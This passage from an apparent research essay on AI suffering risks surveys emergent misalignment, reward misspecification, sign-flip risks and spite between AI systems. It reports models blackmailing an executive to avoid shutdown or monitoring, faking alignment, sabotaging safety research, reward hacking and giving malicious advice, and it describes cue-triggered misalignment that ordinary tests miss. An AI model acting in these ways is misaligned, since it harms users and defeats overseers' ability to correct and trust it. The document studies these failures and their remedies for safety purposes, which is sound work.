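Even a goal that omits nothing can go badly wrong if it gives some value to the wrong things. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study an agent that treats a step towards something good as good in itself. They describe a world with three states:

1. In the common state, the reward is 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step.
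2. The common state leads to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
3. The terminal goal comes next and gives a large reward, M. The agent then has to return to the common state.

The best policy is to always move on, which earns an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. If M is 100 and ε is 1/100, the average is about 0.97. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

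Now suppose the agent's goal is correct except that it values the instrumental goal at 1 instead of −1, where 1 is 1% of the value of the terminal goal. By this standard, staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step and moving on earns 0.99. The agent therefore stays, which gives the worst possible result by the true standard. The error is small compared with M, but the agent can collect the false reward at every step and can reach the terminal goal only about once in a hundred steps.

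To generalise this, Marklund and colleagues use a mixture of the true reward r and the long-run value V\* of being in each state, where V\* counts the rewards that lie ahead. The agent's reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV\*

for some β above 0. (This β has nothing to do with the one in Ziegler and colleagues' penalty.) They prove that however small β is, the agent will choose the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

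The theorem covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to revisit and an agent can linger in unpleasant states that lead to better ones. They also show how the confusion could arise in training. When people choose between two short clips of behaviour, they consider what each clip is likely to lead to, but common methods assume they judge only what happens in the clip. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a reward learned from human judgements climbed a ladder that led towards a key, then stayed at the top indefinitely.

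Their hypothetical AI therapist is more closely related to suffering. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion for gradually longer periods. An AI that valued each short period of resistance for its own sake might never move on to longer ones, because a cured patient would stop coming and earn it no more reward. By the same reasoning, a powerful AI that valued comforting people in distress, rather than freeing them from it, would want a steady supply of distressed people.

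Marklund and colleagues point out that a well-meaning company would correct the therapist's behaviour once it saw what was happening, though the AI might then fixate on another stepping stone. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) recommends that AI systems keep learning about people's preferences while in use, and ask before doing anything drastic. He also describes a method of learning from human choices that estimates rewards and long-run values separately. But even slight remaining confusion between the two is enough to cause the failure in the three-state world.

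### Near-miss risk and alignment effort

If near misses are the main concern, more alignment research does not always reduce the risk. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at rates of 0% and 100% and highest somewhere in between. With no alignment research, developers produce something like a paperclip maximiser and the risk of a near miss is almost zero, while with perfect research the AI shares human values and the risk is zero. The risk peaks somewhere between the two, and nobody knows whether the world has passed that peak.

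In a simple model, alignment research can first raise and then lower the risk of a near miss. Let a be the probability that an AI's goal is aimed at human values, and c the probability that the details are right if it is. The probability of a near miss is then a(1 − c). If research raises a and c together from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, the risk rises from 9% to 25% and falls back to 9%. But if it raises a to 90% and leaves c at 10%, the risk is 81%. The risk therefore depends on the kind of research as well as the amount. Tomasik thinks that people who worry about near misses would achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to increase or reduce alignment research as a whole.

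He also gives a calculation that seems to count against caring about suffering at all. He sets the greatest amount of suffering that anyone could create at 1, and supposes that the future will contain a millionth of that (10^−6) by default. Values that oppose suffering can then prevent at most 10^−6. If their existence also creates a probability p of SignFlip, which would produce the full amount, they add p to expected suffering. They do more harm than good if p is greater than 10^−6.

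The calculation works against people who want to minimise something that is already rare. Someone who wants more paperclips has little to fear from a flipped sign, because most futures contain very few paperclips to lose. The result also depends on an invented figure for how much suffering the default future contains. If that were a thousandth of the possible suffering, the chance of a flip, p, would have to exceed one in a thousand for the result to hold. Since nearly everyone dislikes pain, a flipped AI with ordinary human values would cause a great deal of it anyway, so one more person's concern about suffering might add little to the harm.

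Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and says he has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects it is quite beneficial among people who might research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI's goal. He also doubts that near misses are worse overall than other outcomes. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid causing the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximiser would have no such inhibition if simulating tortured minds were useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what makes a being conscious and so create fewer conscious beings than an aligned one would. Even so, he thinks outcomes close to SignFlip, though very unlikely, could be terrible enough to make near misses especially dangerous.

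### Estimates of the chance of a reversed goal

The OpenAI bug led some people to ask whether SignFlip is as unlikely as it sounds. In an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one commenter put the odds that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed at less than one in a million. In the commenter's experience, a system with such an error usually learns nothing. If it did learn to do harm, the commenter expected its developers to turn it off before it had learned enough to stop them.

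Another commenter had first put the odds at about one in 3,000 and lowered them tenfold because of this argument. The commenter still worried that a system might learn faster than expected, or that its developers might be grossly negligent. Someone else asked whether a flipped AI could pretend to be friendly until its release. The reply was that it would first need time to learn to deceive people, and would behave badly in the meantime.

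These replies assume that an AI acquires its abilities and its goal together. But language models are already capable before post-training begins, which is why GPT-2 could write fluent pornography instead of gibberish. The first commenter accepted that a reversed goal would be possible if developers gave it to an AI that was already very capable, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Present methods fall between the two cases. Post-training changes the model gradually, so a reversed reward should produce visibly bad behaviour early.

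The lowest of these estimates is about the same as the threshold in Tomasik's calculation, but both are guesses, so we can't conclude anything from comparing them. The estimates also cover only simple reversals, not MisconfiguredMinds, where the AI would behave well in most tests.

### Separation from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky sets out a safeguard against SignFlip in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital. He defines a hyperexistential risk as a risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AI's design should be very different from any design that would produce such an outcome. An AI that maximises V breaks this rule, because changing one sign would make it maximise −V. It also has information about exactly which outcome is worst according to V, which another agent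 could use to threaten it.

Keeping an AI well away from any goal that leads to something worse than extinction is a stricter standard than Yudkowsky applies to extinction. He thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, so designers can only try hard to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. But very few goals lead to something worse than extinction, so designers may be able to stay far from all of them. It would then take a great deal of bad luck, on top of any mistakes, to end up with one.

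One apparent solution is to add a decoy, W, to the AI's goal. Under W, the worst possible event is someone writing a certain meaningless number on a piece of paper. If the sign flips, the AI fills the universe with pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But before any flip, the AI would realise that only W makes this event likely, so it would leave W out of any successor it built. Yudkowsky suggests choosing an event that would occur at least once anyway, so that the AI has some reason to keep W, but he prefers a different solution.

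He would avoid giving an early AI a full account of human values, especially of the things people consider worse than death. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid affecting anything its operators hadn't approved. Flipping the sign of its goal would then not make it pursue torture, because nothing in the goal describes torture. Tomasik argues similarly, half in jest, for an AI that values happiness and ignores suffering. If its goal were flipped, that AI would try to minimise happiness, and an empty universe would be enough.

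The principle is hard to apply to systems that learn their values. Arbital concludes that an early AI shouldn't try to learn human values in general, because anything that can identify the best outcomes can also identify the worst. It makes a possible exception for an AI that learns from labelled examples, if the labellers give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. A reader of the entry objects that people's values are comparisons, so it is difficult to learn what they want without learning what they want to avoid.

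OpenAI's experiments give some support to this objection. In the main ones, labellers picked the best of four continuations and never marked the worst. A reward model can still learn from these choices that explicit text is the worst kind, because labellers choose almost anything else over it. To keep a learned goal from including information about which outcomes are worst, labellers would also have to choose at random between death and anything worse, which few people would be willing to do.

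A language model learns about torture from its training text. Penalising it for bad outputs may even add to this knowledge. *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* describes how models can memorise text that training only ever discouraged. Separation could therefore at best apply to a language model's goal, not to its knowledge. Developers would have to prevent the goal from using what the model knows about the worst outcomes, and they have no reliable way to check whether a learned goal does so.

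The safeguard also has a drawback. As another reader of the entry notes, an AI that can't tell death from something worse won't try to avoid the worse outcome if it has to choose between them. The result on omitted attributes makes this more serious, because an AI that optimises hard for an incomplete goal may sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out, including freedom from torment. Separation therefore depends on the AI having little effect on anything outside its task, which is also the first remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. They warn that it will be hard to make an AI avoid affecting the many things nobody has listed.

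## Malicious characters learned from human text

An AI could come to want others to suffer even if no one reversed the sign of its goal. From text full of tyrants, bullies and vengeful narrators, language models learn which traits tend to go together in such characters. If the persona selection model is right, training changes how likely a network is to play each character it has learned. Developers who accidentally reward one trait of a cruel character may therefore get its other traits as well.

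### The insecure code experiments

Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit research organisation Truthful AI discovered emergent misalignment by accident. They reported it in February 2025 and published a version in *Nature* in 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, they wanted to know whether models can describe their own habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code that hackers could exploit and doesn't warn the user.

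The fine-tuned GPT-4o rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. When the researchers asked it about other subjects, it answered that AIs should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, and suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Without the extra training, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often than the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. This suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable, but size isn't the whole explanation, because researchers at Imperial College London later got malicious answers 40% of the time from a model with only 14 billion parameters by training it on bad medical advice,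 risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes the misalignment in one version of Qwen as infrequent but broad in content.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets on which Betley's team also trained models. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly malicious in the original tests. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

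Bayes' rule shows why the request could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious character starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a helpful one has the rest. If the malicious character slips a flaw into its code 90% of the time and the helpful one does so 1% of the time, each flawed example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 90. Three independent examples raise its probability to about 88%. But if the user has asked for flawed code, both characters supply it equally often, and the odds don't change. The fine-tuning used thousands of examples, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

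Emergent misalignment is also different from a loss of safety training. The misaligned model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, and it gave far more malicious answers to innocent questions such as "What's your wish?" than models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests.

### Why different kinds of bad data have similar effects

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any one of these sets made it broadly misaligned, and subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as vulnerable as the ordinary one.

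They then looked for the cause inside the network with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. From 2.1 million features they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and adjusted the strength of each in turn. Ten features affected misalignment most. The most influential, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's rules by giving it a character to play. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

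They think the network learned these characters during pre-training. Strengthening a malicious character makes wrong answers about health more likely, which helps the network fit the new examples, but it also affects how the network answers every other question.

GPT-4o had written the wrong answers after being told to get things wrong, so fine-tuning might have copied the character that this instruction brought out. To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning. The only training signal was a score that rewarded wrong answers, which carries much less information than a full written answer. The model still became misaligned, and in its reasoning it sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". This supports the idea that the character was already available in the network.

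A very small change is enough to bring it out. Turner and colleagues, whose work the OpenAI researchers summarise, changed a single matrix of weights W in the simplest possible way:

W′ = W + αuvᵀ

Here u and v are lists of numbers learned in fine-tuning, and α sets the size of the change. For any input, this addition can shift that matrix's output only along one direction, u, but it still produced emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues also found that different kinds of bad data move a network's activity in similar directions, so a single direction may represent something like "give harmful answers" in general.

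A model that gives bad advice only about health has to learn both the bad advice and a restriction on when to give it. If all the training examples are about health, nothing rewards the model for learning the restriction, just as CoinRun's original levels gave the agent no reason to tell the coin from the wall. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find a narrower solution by varying how fast the model learned at each stage. None of their strong runs fitted the bad examples equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't easily reach a narrower solution, though one may still exist.

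These results suggest that many different mistakes in the data lead to a narrow range of undesirable characters, though the resemblance among them is only rough. The OpenAI team found that models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those fine-tuned on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Several of the ten features involved sarcasm.

### Tracing the characters to their sources

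In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the text from which models learn these characters. They trained four open models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security, which made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. In all four, the training strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to break a model's rules. It weakened features for empathy, refusal and the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B, without any harmful training, made 62% of its answers misaligned. Strengthening features picked at random had almost no such effect.

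Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features. They found descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and submission, first-person accounts of abuse, and a lot of mocking opinion writing. Models fine-tuned on these pages became incoherent but not reliably malicious. The researchers also had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Models fine-tuned on these gave misaligned answers up to 10% of the time, with little loss of coherence. Questions and answers inspired by random pages had a weaker effect.

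The bad examples may attach a character the model already knows to the role of the assistant, rather than teach it a new one. If so, text formatted as a chat would do this more efficiently than a web page. Something about machine-written text may also matter. The experiment can't show that villains in the original training data caused the features, because the companies haven't published that data and the researchers had to search a substitute. Removing pages with villains before pre-training and repeating the experiment would be a better test, but the researchers couldn't afford it.

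### Dark personality traits

For suffering risks, it matters whether a malicious character enjoys hurting others or only wants power. Most of the harmful features Vetter and colleagues found involved power and control. A study of the "Dark Triad" comes closer to measuring cruelty. Psychologists use this name for three related traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends). Some psychologists add sadism as a fourth.

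Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) turned personality questionnaires into training data in *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Each example paired a statement with whichever extreme response, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", indicated more of the target trait. The Machiavellian dataset had only 36 items. They trained 56 versions of seven base models, reversing the answers for half of the versions to produce the opposite traits.

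They tested the models on a different questionnaire about the dark traits, a questionnaire about empathy, moral dilemmas and a game that rewarded lying. The table compares the original models with those trained on all three dark traits together and with the Machiavellian ones.

| Measure | Original models | All three traits | Machiavellian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a harmful act that most moral theories reject | 22.3% | 44.3% | 54.0% |
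| Chose a harmful act that would bring a greater benefit | 49.6% | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| Lies told for gain, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.44 | 1.43 |

The empathy questionnaire measured "affective dissonance", which includes feeling pleasure at other people's pain. The average score fell from 4.64 out of 5 in the original models to 2.39 in the Machiavellian ones. Lower scores seem to mean more of this pleasure, since people with dark traits also scored low and an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to say it enjoys others' pain. So models trained to endorse manipulation also reported something like sadism, though all 36 of their training items came from questionnaires about Machiavellianism. On the dark-trait questionnaire, all four kinds of dark model scored highest on Machiavellianism, even those trained for narcissism or psychopathy, which again suggests that the traits occur together.

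The evidence is limited because much of the test resembled the training. A model that has learned to choose the darker answer on one questionnaire may do the same on another without having a goal of hurting anyone. The dilemmas and the lying game are less like the training data, but they also involved only hypothetical choices. The results also varied widely between models.

### Cheating that spreads

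Reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, is a more realistic starting point than bad medical advice, which nobody deliberately trains a commercial model on. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that allowed cheating. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals.

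Jose and Stastny got a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 programming problems and changed the tests to require wrong answers. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising each test and printing the output it required. The instructions contained hints about both tricks. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Two of the measures involved actions in a simulated office, where a model could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a system to monitor the model, or invent evidence against a colleague to gain influence.

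Wang and colleagues report an earlier OpenAI experiment with a milder outcome. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but gave no malicious answers to the main set of questions. But the toxic persona feature was more active in one of these models. The milder outcome may be due to differences in the tasks, the models or the tests.

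These experiments suggest that rewarding a network for cheating could move it towards a malicious character, if it has learned from human text that cheats tend to be dishonest and hostile. Reward hacking might otherwise seem most likely to produce a fitness-seeker, whose goal is indifferent to suffering, so some of the probability in the formula for expected suffering would shift from indifferent goals to malicious ones.

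### Stories about evil AI

In tests during 2025, Claude Opus 4 controlled the email system of a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In some versions of the test, it blackmailed him up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits this behaviour, which earlier tests had found in models from across the industry.

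In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail threats was internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company's researchers pointed to science fiction in particular. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, the company first suspected that post-training was rewarding the behaviour, but concluded that it came from pre-training and that post-training had failed to discourage it. Nearly all of Claude's alignment training at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tool use.

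Examples of good behaviour helped only a little. Anthropic got better results from examples that explained why an AI would choose to behave well, and from conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. It also used fictional stories about cooperative AIs. NDTV's *Why Did Claude AI Try To Blackmail An Executive?* reports that these changes together reduced the blackmail rate to around 3%, and that Anthropic's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have not attempted blackmail in this testing.

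The remedy's success doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem, because good stories could improve a model's behaviour either way. The test also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, which encourages an AI to protect itself. To measure the influence of the bad stories, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with those stories in its data and one without. The AI in these accounts mainly wants to survive. If Anthropic is right, this is some comfort, because an AI that copied this motive would be dangerous but would have no reason to create suffering for its own sake.

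### Why malice may matter more than indifference

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses largely on how a model might acquire sadism, spitefulness or punitiveness (a readiness to make others suffer for what they have done). The Center used to concentrate on how conflict between AIs could lead to suffering, and now studies these traits as well. It argues that powerful humans with such traits have caused a great deal of suffering, and that powerful AIs with similar traits could bring about something much worse than the destruction of everything valuable. The Center would rather a misaligned AI were indifferent than malicious.

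An indifferent AI would cause suffering only as a by-product. A sadistic AI, like the one in Tomasik's SignFlip example, would have a reason to create minds that can suffer, keep them alive and look for ways to make their suffering worse.

Punitiveness is less extreme, and many people consider it a virtue in moderation, so an AI could learn it from respectable text about justice. But its effects grow with the number of minds within the AI's reach. If there were 10^25 minds around a single star, the upper estimate that Sotala and Gloor cite, an AI that punished only one in a trillion would punish ten trillion, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

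*A Case for Model Persona Research* also lists reasons why the Center's approach might fail. Heavy optimisation might produce the same motives whatever character a model started with. Very capable AIs might have characters very different from human ones, or "persona" might be the wrong concept. The Center calls its work a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. If they don't, human sadism would be a poor guide to an AI's goals, and malicious goals might become less likely. Competition between AIs could still favour spite, even without the influence of human text.

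### Role play or a goal?

A sceptic can accept the results of all these experiments and still deny that any of the models wants to hurt anyone. The Next Web (2026) describes a simple reading of the blackmail case, which is that the test resembled a familiar kind of story and the model continued it in the familiar way. The insecure code experiments also provide some evidence for this kind of reading. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the fine-tuned models aren't coherent and give a nice answer one time and a malicious one the next. When researchers strengthened the feature in Gemma, the villain that emerged sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical. Many of the standard questions also invite a villain's answer, for example by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world.

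The misaligned character is also easy to remove. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well. A capable agent with a settled wish to cause harm would probably resist such changes or hide its wish, but there is no sign that this model did either.

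One reply is that a model with real power can do as much damage by playing a villain as by being one. In the office tests, models used the tools available to them, and a blackmail letter sent in character can still do real harm.

But vast suffering requires more than a single act. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and the model is malicious 20% of the time. If its character is drawn independently at each step, the chance that it is malicious throughout is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the first step fixes the character for the rest, the chance is 20%. The risk therefore depends heavily on how long a character lasts once it appears. Systems with long memories or many communicating copies might keep one for a long time.

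Characters may also become more stable with further training. A commenter on *A Case for Model Persona Research* argued that models are no longer well described as neutral simulators of characters. A system that acts and learns from the results tends to develop a model of itself, the commenter argued, and reinforcement learning on long tasks provides this feedback. The commenter compared such models to people, who can imitate almost anyone but regard one character as their own. If a model's own character were malicious, it would be much closer to a learned goal than the villain in the insecure code experiment.

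Questions about hypothetical wishes can't settle this. A more informative test would be whether a misaligned model gives something up, or works harder, to hurt someone. Zhou and Ackerman's competition could be adapted to test this by offering malicious models harmful prizes.

### Remedies

Inoculation prompting tries to stop a bad behaviour learned in training from leading to others by changing what it implies about the model's character. Developers add an instruction during training that permits or requests the behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use. Jose and Stastny told their model that it only had to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never cheated. This supports the idea that the damage comes from what cheating implies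 about the model's character. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found inoculation the most reliable remedy they tried. However, Golechha and colleagues, who also reproduced misalignment from reward hacking, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their models.

Another approach is to act on the network's internal activity. Runjin Chen and colleagues use the term "persona vector" for a direction in this activity that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to deceive. Developers can monitor such a direction, or push the network along it. In the experiments by Vetter and colleagues, which used features from sparse autoencoders, strengthening a single feature linked to good behaviour had these effects on models trained on bad medical advice:

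| Model | Feature strengthened | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims to be an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

The method worked less well on models trained on bad security advice. The features that best produced misalignment were not always the best ones to suppress, so developers would have to identify the responsible feature in each case.

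Internal features may be more useful as a warning. When the OpenAI team mixed good and bad examples, the model gave misaligned answers only when at least a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, even though the model still passed every question.

Developers could deal with the problem earlier by changing the text from which models first learn. They could remove some of the material about villains, or add material about well-behaved AIs, as Anthropic did with its stories. Jose and Stastny tried adding about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in tests. The model accepted this claim by every measure of belief, defending it in debates and approving of its own cheating. But when reinforcement learning then taught the model to cheat,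 it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

The documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment that they were meant to break. In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions worked as intended, and models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. It therefore seems easier to give a model a new association than to remove an old one, which would make it harder to cancel the effect of centuries of writing about cruelty with a few thousand documents. Other researchers have found that the benefits of text about alignment often fade during later training.

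### Misalignment that returns

Some remedies hide a malicious character without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish dishes contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no malicious answers to ordinary questions. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were malicious, and these went well beyond poisoned food.

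The harmless recipes seem to have taught the model to be malicious only where the bad examples occurred. Being malicious everywhere fit the data in the earlier experiments, which had only bad examples, but it fits less well when the data also includes good ones.

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and found it after several remedies that had seemed to work.

| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from training |
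|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chats | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first three rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in Python. In the last, it was a statement that the answer was for a class. This last result changes how to interpret Betley's original control, since the legitimate purpose had prevented malicious answers only in ordinary conversation. The same model gave almost no malicious answers when trained on secure code. GPT-4o was much less affected by the teaching data, at 0.3%.

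Inoculation prompts can become cues themselves. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, which led GPT-4.1 to give its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced that rate to 1% or less in seven runs out of ten, but restoring the instruction raised it to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often led the model to call itself Hitler. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked better, and only instructions very close to it led the model to do so.

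Ordinary safety tests could easily miss such a character. If one request in 10,000 contains a cue, and the model responds maliciously to 20% of those, a test with 1,000 typical requests would have only about a 2% chance of producing a malicious answer. At the same rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day would produce about 200 malicious answers daily.

After inoculation, models showed less conditional misalignment if they had learned from their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning, or from examples that included reasoning. In GPT-4.1, learning from its own answers cut the misalignment rate under the exact inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6% and removed the effect of similar prompts. It made little difference in Qwen3-32B. Developers who know what went wrong in training can test for the cues that trigger misalignment, but they may not know which of the many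 bad examples in a large dataset created such a cue.

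## Competition, spite and threats between AI systems

An AI could come to want others to suffer even if its training text contained no villains, because hurting a rival is sometimes the best way to win. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if it intrinsically wants to frustrate others, even if only under some conditions. Such an agent may want to harm everyone, the members of a particular group, or only those who have wronged it. An agent that punishes cheaters purely to discourage cheating isn't spiteful by this definition, though it may behave the same way.

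Spite gives an AI a reason to cause suffering, and it could also make AIs more willing to fight each other when they could have settled.

### Four ways training could select for spite

Spite can work as a commitment device. If other agents know that an AI would enjoy hurting them, they expect it to carry out its threats and are more likely to give in. The AI then earns more reward, so training strengthens its spite. The AI can still want to hurt others as an end in itself, because training selects the preference for its effects and the AI need not know about them. A commenter on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* found this confusing, since a preference that serves a strategy seemed to be a means rather than an end. Similarly, people get angry with cheats without calculating that a reputation for anger protects them, although that protection may be why the tendency evolved.

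Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward. Suppose two agents would each score 10 in a game, but one of them can take an action that lowers its own score by 1 point and its rival's by 2. Training that rewards agents for their own scores discourages this action, while training that keeps whichever agent scores higher encourages it, because it turns a tie into a 1-point lead. An agent that simply wanted its rival to score badly would do well under the second kind of training.

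This works best when there are few rivals. With ten rivals, the same action lowers their average score by only 0.2, so the agent ends up 0.8 points behind the average. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, reached a similar conclusion about evolution. In a finite population, stable behaviour lowers competitors' payoffs as well as raising the individual's own, and this effect is stronger in smaller populations.

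An AI that learns from people may pick up spite by imitation. Few people want to harm everyone, but nearly all want to punish wrongdoers, and people often retaliate when they gain nothing by it. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side must lose for the other to gain, so an AI could learn spite from their behaviour even if the negotiators feel none. Another commenter on the post cited a survey of 1,261 people in which spitefulness correlated with sadism (0.59) and psychopathy (0.74). As with the Dark Triad models, an AI that learns one of these traits may pick up the others.

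Finally, spite can result from a failure of generalisation. Revenge probably evolved because it deters people from doing harm, but people playing economic games take revenge even on partners they know they won't meet again. Macé and colleagues describe how something similar could happen in AI. Suppose several agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a cheat forever. Nobody cheats, so the punishment never happens in training, and nothing selects against its harshness. Training never tests how the agents treat cheats, just as it never tested how the CoinRun agent would treat a coin in an unusual place. A simple desire to hurt cheats may also be easier to learn than a rule for how much punishment is enough to deter them.

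### When spite is stable

Economists have studied the commitment effect with models in which evolution selects preferences instead of actions. Agents act rationally on their preferences, but their success depends on their fitness, which may differ from what they prefer. Inner misalignment has the same structure, with the training score in place of fitness.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a game in which agents i and j each choose a number, a, and agent i's fitness is

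uᵢ = aᵢ(κaⱼ + m − aᵢ)

Here m is a positive constant, and κ determines how one agent's choice affects the other's payoff. Each agent maximises its own payoff plus w times the other's, so it is altruistic if w is positive and spiteful if w is negative. If agents know each other's preferences, the only evolutionarily stable value is

w = κ/(2 − κ)

A population with this value resists invasion by agents with any other value. Evolution favours altruism when κ is positive, so that agents' actions help each other, and spite when κ is negative.

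For example, if κ is −1 and m is 12, the game is like competition between two firms with no production costs. Each firm chooses how much to sell, and every extra unit lowers the price for both. The stable w is −1/3, so a firm counts each point its rival earns as a loss of a third of a point. The table gives the payoffs of a selfish firm (w = 0) and a spiteful one (w = −1/3).

| Firm | Against a selfish rival | Against a spiteful rival |
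|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 16.00 | 12.96 |
| Spiteful | 17.28 | 13.50 |

A firm earns more by being spiteful whatever its rival is like, but two spiteful firms both earn less than two selfish ones. Spite raises a firm's profit because a selfish rival that expects it to overproduce cuts its own output from 4 units to 3.6.

If the rival can't see the preference, it keeps selling 4 units, and the spiteful firm earns 15.56, less than the 16 it could have earned by being selfish. Possajennikov reaches the same conclusion for this kind of model in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*. Spite is stable for a large range of payoffs when preferences are known, but only selfish preferences are stable when they are hidden. Commitment is therefore more plausible as a source of spite in AIs that can inspect each other's code or learn about each other over many encounters.

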